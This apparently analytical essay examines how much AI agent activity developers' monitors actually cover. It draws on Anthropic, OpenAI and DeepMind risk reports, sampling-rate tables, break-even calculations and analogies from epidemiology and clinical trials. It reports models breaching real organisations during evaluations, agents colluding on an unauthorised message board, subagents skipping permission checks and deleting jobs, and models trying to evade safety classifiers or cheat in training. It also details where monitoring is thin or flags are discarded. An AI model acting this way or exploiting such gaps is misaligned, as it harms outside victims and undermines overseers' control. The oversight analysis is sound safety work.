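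When a risk is described only in words, readers also can't see how sensitive the conclusion is to the level of oversight. An analyst could halve c in a formula and recalculate the risk, but "likely to be mitigated" gives them nothing to recalculate. Anthropic's readers therefore can't tell whether Claim 5 would still hold if the company's monitors read half as much as Anthropic believes.

### What monitoring did in the earlier reports

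Anthropic's earlier arguments relied less on monitoring. Its 2025 pilot report described risk as of early summer 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) restates the conclusion that sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic also applied this conclusion to future models within a stated scope. This extended the conclusion's assumptions to those models too, so the monitoring would have had to keep up as people gave them more work.

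Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) gave the same rating for sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It made four numbered claims: that earlier models and the training process gave little reason to expect dangerous goals, that tests had found none, that the model couldn't have undermined those tests, and that it had limited ability to reason in secret or carry out long tasks. None of these claims is about detecting sabotage as it happens, and the report discusses monitoring only after them, as one of the mitigations.

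Yet in the same report Anthropic considers catastrophic sabotage very unlikely if people review and revise everything a weak model does. It considers such harm highly plausible if models routinely carry out important technical work "with very little human oversight", as senior employees do, with the likelihood depending on the models' goals and the extent of monitoring. Opus 4.6 was already working at Anthropic both with and without human operators, but the company didn't say how much of its work it did each way. With that figure, readers could have told which scenario was closer.

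The February rating could still have been justified despite a bad coverage figure, provided that the four claims about the model held. By August, Anthropic had devoted two numbered claims to mitigation. As models become more capable, it gets harder to argue that they couldn't do serious harm, so risk assessments have to depend more on catching them.

Anthropic also narrowed a statement about monitoring between the two reports. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview, it clarified that testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the full system, according to the report's changelog. This matters for k because a test of one component can't show how often harmful actions never reach that component.

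### What METR's reviews could check

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk arguments several times, with varying access. For the pilot, METR received redacted and unredacted drafts, and Anthropic asked it whether the redactions were appropriate. In March, METR (2026) published its review of the separate *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6, covering the public version of 11 February and a revised version of 3 March.

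In its full review of the March version, METR refers to the model's risk "in the presence of the security and monitoring safeguards", acknowledging that the risk is conditional on them. METR drew on Anthropic's report, unpublished material from the company, and its own estimate of how long a task Opus 4.6 can complete. That estimate is independent evidence of what the model can do, but not of how much of the model's activity anyone examines. METR looked at the latter only through a separate exercise in which one of its staff attacked the monitors.

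METR's lighter review of the August misalignment argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions during the process. According to thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

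Reviewers who work from a developer's report can find faulty reasoning or claims with too little evidence, but they can't discover that the monitors read less than the report assumes. Agreement between Anthropic and METR on the word "low" therefore gives some reassurance about the reasoning but very little about c.

METR had much more information for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), because Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other data. METR could also disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything important. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress due to automation.

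This disagreement also affects oversight, because Anthropic plans to complete certain safeguards by the time its models reach the threshold. One of them, which it calls "eyes on everything", is to keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI systems analyse them. According to thezvi, Anthropic is still some way from completing all of these safeguards. If METR's suspicion is right, the models may have reached the threshold before the planned oversight was in place.

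### DeepMind's premise about human employees

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro that depends on oversight in a less obvious way. DeepMind concludes that the model can't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. It argues that a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances. It then uses test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't have both.

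DeepMind bases the requirement for such exceptional stealth on the premise that "[h]umans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm." It reasons that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over companies, so an AI under comparable oversight would need to be at least as stealthy as those employees. In the terms used here, this means k is close to 1 against anyone less skilled, but DeepMind doesn't derive that from values of c, r or s.

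*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review by a team of six outside reviewers, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for breaking a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence and then searching for defeaters, which are specific reasons a claim might be false. They first read the case independently, then checked its scope and logic, mapped ways the model could cause harm, weighed the evidence, and built cases against the conclusion.

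DeepMind labelled the evidence for its premise about human oversight as "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found a short paragraph of reasoning, which they describe as an intuitive analogy, but no formal threat modelling, worked examples, case studies or data.

The reviewers also looked for cases where the premise fails. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses that they put at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Both companies had ordinary controls, but a single faulty change that reached an important system was enough to cause these losses without any stealth.

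How much these examples weaken DeepMind's safety case depends on what counts as severe harm. The safety case doesn't define the term, so the reviewers set their own threshold, which includes losses above $1 billion. The losses from CrowdStrike meet it, but those from Knight Capital don't. Another DeepMind paper describes severe harm as significant harm to humanity, and DeepMind could reasonably exclude both examples by that standard. Both were also accidents, whereas the safety case concerns deliberate harm by a model.

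Still, the examples weaken the argument that oversight would force a hostile model to be highly stealthy. Such a model could submit the same kind of faulty update, and a reviewer who would miss an honest mistake would probably miss a deliberate one that looked identical. The model would then need access and a plausible error, which is much less demanding than matching the skill of the best human saboteurs.

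DeepMind's analogy also holds only if the AI gets oversight comparable to an employee's. The safety case applies to "internal deployment", but the reviewers couldn't tell which teams would use the model, for what, or under which oversight mechanisms. The term could mean a few research groups or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. Without that information, nobody can tell what share of the model's work would receive even ordinary review. The reviewers add that staff who come to rely on AI may let their controls weaken, which a later model could exploit.

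The reviewers had only limited contact with DeepMind, which clarified the intent of its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft. They praised the company for publishing an unusually explicit argument and releasing its tests, but they couldn't establish whether it had used the safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or had meant it as exploratory research. Exploratory research can leave an untested premise about oversight for later papers to examine, but if DeepMind relied on that premise to deploy the model, someone should have checked it first.

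## What coverage has been measured, and what have failures revealed?

OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures for how much of their internal agents' activity they monitor. In 2026, models from both companies broke into the systems of real organisations during evaluations, and neither company noticed at the time. The figures may still be accurate, because each covers only certain kinds of traffic.

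### OpenAI's 99.9%

In March 2026 OpenAI said it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, using GPT-5.4 Thinking as the monitor. In standard internal coding deployments, according to IT Brief UK, the monitor receives the whole conversation, including the agent's written reasoning, its commands and their output. People see only the interactions that the monitor flags. OpenAI said the more serious ones go to human review within 30 minutes, which is soon enough to interrupt slow sabotage but too late to stop a harm that takes five minutes.

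The 99.9% figure is a share of internal coding traffic. The remaining traffic, less than 0.1%, is mostly in bespoke or local setups, which could well be riskier than ordinary coding. If harmful attempts were 100 times as frequent in that traffic as in the rest, the monitor would still read about 91% of all attempts in internal coding. It would miss half of them only if they were about 1,000 times as frequent there. OpenAI's figure can therefore serve as an estimate of c for internal coding even if the unmonitored traffic is considerably riskier than the rest.

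The figure doesn't cover other surfaces, so OpenAI could close the remaining gap and still have no monitor on its most dangerous evaluations.

High coverage also doesn't guarantee high recall. OpenAI's main published evidence on recall is that the monitor flagged every case that employees had independently reported. The strength of this evidence depends partly on the number of reports. If employees had reported 20 cases and the monitor had flagged them all, we could be 95% confident that its recall on cases of that kind was at least 86%. With five cases, that lower bound would be only 55%.

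The larger problem, which GovAI raised, is that employees may notice only obvious cases. OpenAI's monitor also flagged behaviour that no employee had reported, which reflects well on the monitor but confirms that employees miss things. The comparison with employee reports does rule out a monitor so poor that it misses what an ordinary colleague would spot.

After monitoring flagged one case, OpenAI revised a developer prompt (standing instructions the agent receives before its task) because the wording had encouraged the misbehaviour. IT Brief UK reports that similar incidents became less frequent but didn't stop. A repair like this reduces the number of future attempts but doesn't raise the response rate s.

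### Anthropic's sampling rates

Anthropic's figures are more detailed and much less favorable. They describe its internal traffic as of mid-July 2026, when two AI monitors read different parts of it after the fact. The table follows the breakdown in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the commentary on the company's report. A scaffold is the software that lets a model run commands and work through a task in steps. Extended thinking is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts.

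| Internal traffic | Monitor | What the monitor reads | Sampling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with extended thinking, from common agent scaffolds | Claude Opus 4.6 | The model's output only | No subsampling |
| Output with extended thinking and signs of tool use | Claude Opus 4.6 | The model's output only | 5% |
| Impactful tool calls from common coding scaffolds | Claude Opus 4.8 | Prompt and output | 25% |
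| Other internal API traffic with signs of tool use | Claude Opus 4.8 | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| All other traffic | Claude Opus 4.8 | Prompt and output | 0.02%, applied inconsistently |

Anthropic's coverage in this table ranges from 100% to 0.02%, depending on the row. The top row resembles OpenAI's figure, but it applies only to output with extended thinking from the common scaffolds, and the monitor receives that output without the prompt. Without the prompt, the monitor can't reliably tell whether an agent that deletes a directory is following instructions or ignoring them.

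The newer monitor is the only one that sees the context, including the prompt, but it samples just 25% of calls. Each sampled call includes the earlier part of the transcript, so the monitor reads more than 25% of the tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) from Anthropic's agent scaffolds, but still only about half.

OpenAI's 99.9% and Anthropic's 50% aren't comparable, so they don't show that OpenAI watched twice as much of what its agents did. OpenAI's figure is the share of traffic that its monitor processes with the full conversation attached. Anthropic's closest equivalent is the share of scaffold tokens that reach the Opus 4.8 monitor. The two companies may also define "coding" differently. Neither figure applies to the evaluations where the serious incidents happened.

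Anthropic chose to sample important coding actions at 1,250 times the rate of the traffic in the bottom row. This makes sense if harmful attempts are concentrated in ordinary coding work, but the summer's incidents happened in evaluations.

### What happens to the flags

The monitors' flagging rate is only an upper limit on the share of harmful actions that people hear about, because a filter can discard flagged actions before anyone reviews them. In two of Anthropic's own tests, the filter between its monitors and its reviewers discarded most of the real cases. If a monitor flags 80% of harmful actions and the filter keeps fewer than half of those, fewer than 40% reach a reviewer, even where the monitor reads everything. Anthropic has a good reason to use a filter, because its staff read only about 50 transcripts a week and would otherwise spend most of that time on false alarms.

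Reviewers can also dismiss correct flags, which Anthropic reports happened with its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which a model practises and is rewarded for success. Automated monitors flag environments that a model could beat by cheating, and a person decides what to do about each one. By the spring of 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags as false alarms, and the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic says it is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

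Those reviewers were judging training tasks, not agents' conduct, so their error rate (which Anthropic didn't give) wouldn't apply directly to reviewers of agent transcripts. But both groups face more flags than they have time to examine, and many of the flags are false. An analyst who sets s close to 1 because a person reads every surviving flag is assuming that the person judges them correctly.

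Losses at each stage also affect the rates of misbehaviour that companies report. Anthropic wrote in the system card released with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 that internal monitoring had caught occasional attempts to circumvent safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately. The company put the rate below 0.01%.

This rate counts only caught attempts, so the true rate must be at least as high. Suppose a monitor reads 25% of the traffic and recognises 80% of the attempts it reads. It catches one attempt in five, so a caught rate of 0.01% of all traffic would imply a true rate of 0.05%. If the 0.01% referred only to the traffic the monitor read, the true rate would be 0.0125%. The true rate implied by the same published number can therefore differ fourfold, depending on whether the denominator is all traffic or only the traffic read.

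Even a very low rate can produce many events. Pistillo and colleagues' estimates imply at least 50 million transcripts a week on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. One in 10,000 of those would be 5,000 transcripts a week, a hundred times as many as the reviewers read.

### From one tool to most agents

The July rates reflected broader monitoring than before. In its February risk report, Anthropic described automatic offline monitoring of internal use of one tool, Claude Code. At the time, the company was widely using Claude Opus 4.6 for research, model training, security and work on safeguards. METR's exercise in March found that the monitoring missed agents outside Claude Code. By July, Anthropic was also sampling other internal traffic, some of it at very low rates.

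On 31 August Anthropic announced that it had extended offline monitoring to "most other forms of internal frontier agentic usage". The announcement shows that more surfaces now have some coverage, but an analyst can't derive a value of c from it because it gave no sampling rates, and a monitor can read as little as 0.2% of a surface. The July table predates this change, so it can't be assumed to describe October.

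The other changes Anthropic announced that day may matter more, because they act before the harm. The classifier that now blocks escape attempts in its evaluations also looks for unexpected internet access, and when it flags something, it ends the task and alerts a person. After pausing its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, the company built a similar classifier for them, modified so that training wouldn't reward the model for avoiding detection. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments still needed manual review or an updated classifier.

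Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to monitor them continuously. The monitor should follow the model's thinking, actions and network activity, and a run that leaves its permitted scope should end at once. Coverage of these evaluations now depends partly on other organisations, which have agreed to do the monitoring. The request addresses a weakness, because an outside partner had built the environments in which the earlier breaches took place. However, the coverage these organisations have agreed to provide is still a planned figure until someone checks it.

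### How long failures went unnoticed

A sampling rate can apply only to a surface the company knows about. In each of the following cases, a company was mistaken about a surface or hadn't thought of it as one.

| Failure | What the company was relying on | What was in place | How it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors' chats at Anthropic | Filters against biological weapons | No filters, and no record of flags | Trigger not reported | 11 months |
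| Misuse of an API key by contractors | Contractors using only their assigned models | An open route to other models | A tip from outside | Several weeks |
| Agents on a sensitive cluster at Anthropic | Offline monitoring of internal agents | No logs or monitoring of that employee's agents | An agent deleted many jobs | Not reported |
| Three breaches during Anthropic's evaluations | Environments with no internet access, and reviews of a sample | Open internet access | A search of old transcripts | About three months for the earliest |
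| A fourth breach during Anthropic's evaluations | The first search of old transcripts | A set of transcripts that the search had missed | Preparation of records for METR | About seven months |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | A sealed test environment | No monitor on the agents' written reasoning | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | About a week |

### Filters that never ran

Anthropic first deployed models with these filters in May 2025. According to The Next Web, the filters didn't run from then until April 2026 on the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors chat with the models and rate their answers. Coverage of these chats was therefore zero from the first day, and a single test on the platform at launch could have revealed this.

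Outside vendors had vetted the roughly 50,000 people with access, but Anthropic concedes that many of these vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable people it worries about. The company had therefore left its weakest filter on people it knew little about. Most of them could also hold open-ended conversations with the model instead of only rating a fixed set of answers.

Since nobody had recorded the flags, Anthropic went back to the transcripts it had kept and ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every human turn from the period, with instructions to flag harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them on the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning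 misuse, although a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful purposes.

The review is fairly good evidence that nothing terrible happened, because it covered the whole period instead of a sample. The classifier flagged 378 red-teaming transcripts, so it could recognise at least some dangerous conversations, but Anthropic doesn't know how many red-teaming transcripts it missed and so can't estimate its recall from them. Anthropic also argues that serious help with a weapon would take weeks of repeated conversation, and most of these chats were short.

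In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic also found that a handful of people working for its data-labelling vendors had used a weakness in one of the same platforms to get an API key, which allows direct use of the models. The route had been open for several weeks. For about two of them, it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the blocking filters against biological weapons.

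Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day. Those 90 minutes are evidence of an excellent response rate, but only for problems that somebody reports. The total delay was several weeks, nearly all of it before anyone at the company knew. The gap in filters also ended in April. The tip may have led Anthropic to look more closely at the platforms, but neither The Next Web nor the commentary connects the two discoveries.

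### An accident that exposed unmonitored agents

The third case in the table began when an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company wasn't logging this employee's use of AI, and its automated offline monitoring didn't cover it either. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, old instructions that nobody had revisited caused the agent to launch subagents with permission checks turned off. One of the subagents then deleted many jobs.

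People found out because the jobs were missing. If the subagent had copied files or altered an experiment instead, they might have noticed nothing. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake. That is plausible, but the company can't confirm it because, without monitoring, the deletion went unseen and left no record to examine.

Anthropic has since added blocking controls that it thinks would very likely have prevented the subagents from skipping the checks. But in its August risk report, the company acknowledged that offline monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters. Two weeks later, alongside the wider offline monitoring, it said it was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. These would address the cause directly, since this employee doesn't seem to have been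 trying to avoid monitoring.

How far back a company can look also depends on how long it keeps its data. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models, including data from customers who had been promised that it would keep none. Its reason is that some attacks look harmless one request at a time, and it says it has caught several only by looking across many requests. Keeping data for 30 days would help with those attacks, but most of the delays in the table are longer than that. If a failure took three months to notice, the records of it would already have been deleted. The contractors' chats and evaluation transcripts were available for later searches only because Anthropic had kept them for longer.

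### The evaluation breaches

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Anadolu Agency, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), reported that the evaluations dated back to April. In each one, the model's task was to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic began looking for such incidents only after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI's models had escaped from a test.

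The first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts. thezvi describes these as 141,006 occasions on which a model had unintended access to the internet. Anthropic, in its later assessment of the incidents, describes them more cautiously as transcripts in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access during a cyber evaluation. By Anthropic's description, the figure is the number of transcripts searched, not the number of failures.

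That search also missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant ones because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. In August, while assembling records for METR, the company found the missing transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Its estimate of the number of incidents had therefore been too low for several weeks after the search began.

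Thin sampling may not explain why routine monitoring found none of this, even though Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. The three incidents disclosed in July involved six runs, because Opus 4.7 had attacked the same target in four separate runs. Each run lasted at least about ten hours. If the models made one call a minute, the six runs would contain at least 3,600 calls, and even a 0.2% sample would be expected to include about seven of them.

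Some of those seven calls would have come before the attack and shown nothing wrong. But if several did show the attack, then either the monitor failed to recognise it or a later filter discarded the flag, and a higher sampling rate would have helped little. Alternatively, these evaluations may not have been in the sample. Published accounts don't establish which of these happened, which matters because c, r and s each need a different repair.

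Anthropic has since tested its safeguards against the incidents and found that its new blocking monitors catch the behaviour reliably. The cyber classifiers on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the July incidents, and the classifiers that block dangerous actions in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two. Its new offline monitors, which read the models' reasoning, would have missed the incident involving Mythos 5 even if they had read every transcript. That incident worried Anthropic most, because the model had published malicious software that 15 real systems installed.

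The good results are weaker evidence than success on new cases would be, because Anthropic built the blocking monitors in response to these incidents and already knew what they had to catch. The failure is more informative, because the offline monitors had the same advantage and still missed the worst case.

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including those from training environments, subagents and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, just under 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

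This is the most thorough check that either company has described, and it makes it unlikely that many similar breaches remain undetected, though it doesn't prove that there are none. The search found all four known incidents, but at the usual 95% confidence level, that result is consistent with a search that catches only 47% of such cases. All four came from evaluations built by the same partner, so they are a poor test of whether the search would detect a different kind of incident. METR has signed an agreement to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

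### How outsiders shortened the delay

The attack on Hugging Face took much less time to discover. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), it lasted from 11 to 13 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack four days earlier, on 16 July.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. A monitor that sampled only 0.2% of these would have read about 140. It may not have understood them, but even such thin coverage might have given OpenAI a chance to intervene.

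The models' actions in the UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5 were also discovered quickly. The institute ran the test between 25 and 28 July, and by 4 August it had reported that models had acted against real targets. It had given the models internet access on purpose, so it probably had more reason to check what they did online than Anthropic's partner and staff had in the company's four incidents. They believed the models couldn't reach the internet, so they didn't expect to find any activity there.

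In both cases the delay was about a week, compared with three to seven months for the breaches Anthropic found itself. Two cases can't establish a rule, and victims can report only the attacks they notice. Sabotage inside a developer has no outside victim to report it, so analysts shouldn't apply the one-week delay to it.

### Counting the gaps

Anthropic reasonably concluded that the discovery of its missing filters implied an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". One gap of that size refutes the assumption that safeguards run wherever a company believes they do. But six failures don't show how common such gaps are, because there is no count of the surfaces on which everything worked.

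The way failures come to light also distorts the sample. A monitor that stops an agent in time leaves little to report, so a list of incidents makes monitoring look worse than it is. In February, for example, Anthropic noticed while training Mythos Preview that the model was learning to cheat, and it rolled back three days of training. Few people would list that as an oversight failure. But lists also omit failures that do no visible damage and that nobody thinks to look for, which makes monitoring look better than it is. The known cases don't show which distortion is larger.

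Comparing companies by the number of failures they have disclosed would be especially unfair. Four of the six publicly documented failures with dates or causes involve Anthropic's evaluations or its contractors' platforms, but The Next Web points out that no rival has published anything comparable about its safeguards. A company that had not searched 481 million transcripts would have found fewer incidents. Even Anthropic's list is incomplete. Anthropic had an instance of Mythos 5 review its August report, and the model's review included the objection that one fully redacted incident was among the most informative about alignment. A model's review of its own developer's report calls for some caution, but Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair.

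To learn how common gaps are, a company would have to check all its surfaces, or a random sample of them, and count the ones that fail. Anthropic did something like this for its training environments in April, when it froze changes to them for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for faults ranging from opportunities to cheat to simple misconfiguration. That figure measures faulty tasks, not unmonitored agents, but it is a rate because Anthropic knew how many environments it had. The equivalent for oversight would be the share of surfaces where the monitor a company believes is running is actually running.

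## How low could coverage be before the conclusion changes?

A developer that doesn't know its coverage can still work out how much coverage it needs for its conclusion to hold. It recalculates the risk at different values of c and looks for the value where the risk crosses the developer's limit. It doesn't have to estimate how likely any particular level of coverage is.

In the invented example with one irreversible act, the developer accepts a yearly risk of up to 1%. If recall and the response rate keep their assumed values, the yearly risk is 2% × (1 − 0.72c), where c is coverage.

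| Coverage | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00% |
| 25% | 1.64% |
| 50% | 1.28% |
| 75% | 0.92% |
| 90% (assumed) | 0.70% |
| 100% | 0.56% |

If the developer knows nothing about c, it can conclude only that the risk lies between 0.56% and 2%. The limit falls inside that range, so the developer can't yet tell whether the risk is acceptable.

### Break-even coverage

Break-even coverage is the lowest coverage at which the conclusion still holds. Setting the risk equal to the limit and solving for c gives

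break-even coverage = (1 − limit / a) / (r × s)

For the invented developer, the lowest coverage that would still justify going ahead is 0.5 / 0.72, or about 69%. The developer assumed 90%, so its estimate could be about 20 percentage points too high and going ahead would still be right.

It is often easier to check whether coverage exceeds 69% than to measure it exactly. In the earlier example, the developer watches only its coding tool, so coverage equals the share of harmful attempts that would come from coding. The conclusion then holds if no more than about 31% of attempts would come from evaluations, which security staff could reasonably debate. They would have little to debate if they learned that the company samples its most dangerous surface at 0.2%, because coverage would then very likely be below 69%.

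### Changing two inputs at once

The break-even coverage of 69% depends on the other inputs, which the developer has also assumed. If recall is 0.6 instead of 0.8, break-even coverage rises to 93%. If recall is 0.5, the risk is 1.1% even with full coverage, so more monitoring of the same quality would not be enough. The table gives break-even coverage for several combinations of recall and response rate.

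| Recall | Response rate 0.9 | Response rate 0.8 | Response rate 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 62% | 69% | 79% |
| 0.8 | 69% | 78% | 89% |
| 0.7 | 79% | 89% | Fails at any coverage |
| 0.6 | 93% | Fails at any coverage | Fails at any coverage |
| 0.5 | Fails at any coverage | Fails at any coverage | Fails at any coverage |

A developer that varied only coverage would miss most of this. It might report a comfortable margin of 20 points even though a modest error in recall would eliminate it.

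The chance that the model attempts harm, a, matters just as much. If it is 3% instead of 2%, break-even coverage is 93%, and above about 3.6% the projection fails even at full coverage. If it is 1% or less, the developer needs no oversight to stay within its limit.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends a similar exercise for Bayesian networks, models that link the probabilities of many events. An analyst varies the inputs to find out which ones affect the final risk most and how far each can move before the risk becomes intolerable. The paper suggests setting intermediate limits as well as red lines. The hypothetical developer might investigate if coverage fell to 80% and stop deployment if it fell to 70%, which would leave some time for repairs in between.

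### What each assumption buys

Varying an input across a range doesn't show which values are believable. The economist Charles Manski addresses this problem with a method called partial identification. The analyst starts with the widest range that the data allow, then adds assumptions one at a time and reports how much each narrows the range. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, Manski (2025) calls the underlying trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility: stronger assumptions make a conclusion less believable.

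The closest parallel to unmonitored AI activity is probably untested people in an epidemic. In *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, Manski and Molinari (2020) asked how many people in Illinois, New York and Italy had caught the virus by 6 April 2020. They divided the population into people who had tested positive, people who had tested negative and people who had not been tested, about whom they had no data. They treated every positive result as correct and assumed that between 10% and 40% of those who had tested negative were infected.

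Only about 0.5% of people in Illinois had taken a test. With no assumption about the other 99.5%, the possible infection rates spanned at least 99.5 percentage points, so the tests barely narrowed the range. Manski and Molinari then assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, because testing rules favoured people with symptoms or close contact with a case. This narrowed the range to between 0.1% and 51.7%.

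This range is still very wide, but even a wide range can settle a question if all of it lies on one side of the relevant number. In Italy, 12.5% of confirmed cases had died. Manski and Molinari found that the death rate among everyone infected could be at most 8.6%, so 12.5% was too high an estimate for all infections.

The invented developer can calculate its own bounds the same way, holding the chance of an attempt at 2%. Each row of the table keeps the assumptions from the rows above it.

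| Assumption added | Possible coverage | Possible yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| None about oversight | 0–100% | 0–2% |
| Recall is 0.8 and the response rate is 0.9 | 0–100% | 0.56–2% |
| The developer examines all coding traffic, and at least half of harmful attempts would occur there | 50–100% | 0.56–1.28% |
| At least 70% of harmful attempts would occur there | 70–100% | 0.56–0.99% |

Only the last assumption brings the whole range under 1%, so that is the claim for reviewers to challenge and for the developer to support with evidence.

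Manski and Molinari's assumption about the untested could easily be wrong for AI agents. The equivalent assumption is that unexamined actions are no more likely to be harmful than examined ones, so a company that examined 90% of its traffic would also examine at least 90% of harmful attempts. This would be reasonable for a company that had put its monitors where the danger was greatest. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into real systems during evaluations, which the companies watched less closely than ordinary coding, and a capable model might misbehave more when it thinks nobody is watching.

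Random selection provides a better argument. Manski and Molinari note that if health authorities had tested people at random, assuming the same infection rate among tested and untested people would have been credible. A company that samples one surface at random can make the same assumption for that surface, but it learns nothing about surfaces it doesn't sample.

### Tipping points in medical research

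Medical statisticians use a version of the break-even test when patients drop out of clinical trials. It is convenient to assume that these patients would have done about as well as similar patients who stayed. *Tipping Point Sensitivity Analysis for Missing Data in Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2025) says this assumption is often strong and unrealistic, since patients may leave because the treatment isn't working.

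In a tipping-point analysis, the statistician makes the assumed results of the missing patients worse and worse until the trial's conclusion no longer holds. Say 100 patients take a drug and 20 drop out. Of the 80 who remain, 48 recover, against 50 out of 100 on a placebo. If the missing patients recovered at the same rate as the others, the drug wins by 60 to 50. It stops winning only if no more than two of the missing 20 recovered. Doctors can then judge whether so poor a result is plausible. (A real analysis would usually look for the point where the difference stops being statistically significant, which comes sooner.)

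*One-way versus two-way tipping point analysis for robustness assessment* (2026) says that regulators, including the US Food and Drug Administration, require such tests. Sensitivity analysis is meant to explore how robust a trial's main conclusions are, according to guidance from ICH (2020), the international body that harmonises drug regulators' technical requirements. A one-way test usually changes the assumption for one group of patients, and a two-way test changes it separately for both groups, much as the table above varies recall and the response rate.

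The same method can be applied to unexamined actions. Suppose the invented developer's 90% is a share of traffic, and an unexamined action is m times as likely to be harmful as an examined one. The share of harmful actions it examines is then

c = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1m)

This reaches the break-even level of 69% when m is about 4, so the developer's conclusion holds if unexamined traffic is up to about four times as dangerous as the rest. In the earlier case where half of all attempts came from evaluations, m was nine, so the projection failed.

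The point at which the conclusion changes depends heavily on how much traffic the developer examines. With the same recall and response rate, if a company examined 99.9% of its traffic, the conclusion would hold until the unexamined traffic was about 440 times as dangerous as the examined traffic. At 50%, it would hold only if the unexamined traffic were less than half as dangerous, which few people would believe without a good reason.

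The comparison with trial dropouts has limits. A statistician knows how many results are missing because the trial has a list of everyone who enrolled, but an AI company may have forgotten about some of its surfaces. Patients also don't usually leave a trial to hide their results, while a misaligned agent might avoid monitored surfaces to hide what it does, in which case m could be very large.

Another test similar to the break-even test applies to studies that compare people without randomly assigning their treatment. Such a study might find that people who take a supplement live longer, but only because richer people are more likely to take it and also tend to live longer. Statisticians call wealth a confounder in this case. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, introduced the E-value, which is the minimum strength of association, on the risk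 ratio scale, that an unrecorded confounder would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away a result, given the factors already measured.

For an observed risk ratio RR above 1, the formula is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

If a treatment appears to double a risk, the E-value is about 3.4. A confounder could explain the whole doubling only if its risk ratios with the treatment and the outcome were both at least 3.4, or if one was lower and the other was high enough to compensate.

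The ratio m is similar to an E-value, since it measures how strong the link between being unexamined and being harmful would have to be to overturn the projection. But an E-value can be calculated from the study's observed risk ratio, while the tipping point of four also depends on the developer's guesses for a, r and s. If recall were 0.6, the tipping point would fall to about 0.7.

Researchers often use E-values because they can't go back and record the missing factor, but a company can usually count the transcripts its monitors read, even afterwards. A reassuring tipping point is therefore a poor reason not to measure coverage, although it may show that a rough measurement is enough.

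### Searching for the combinations that fail

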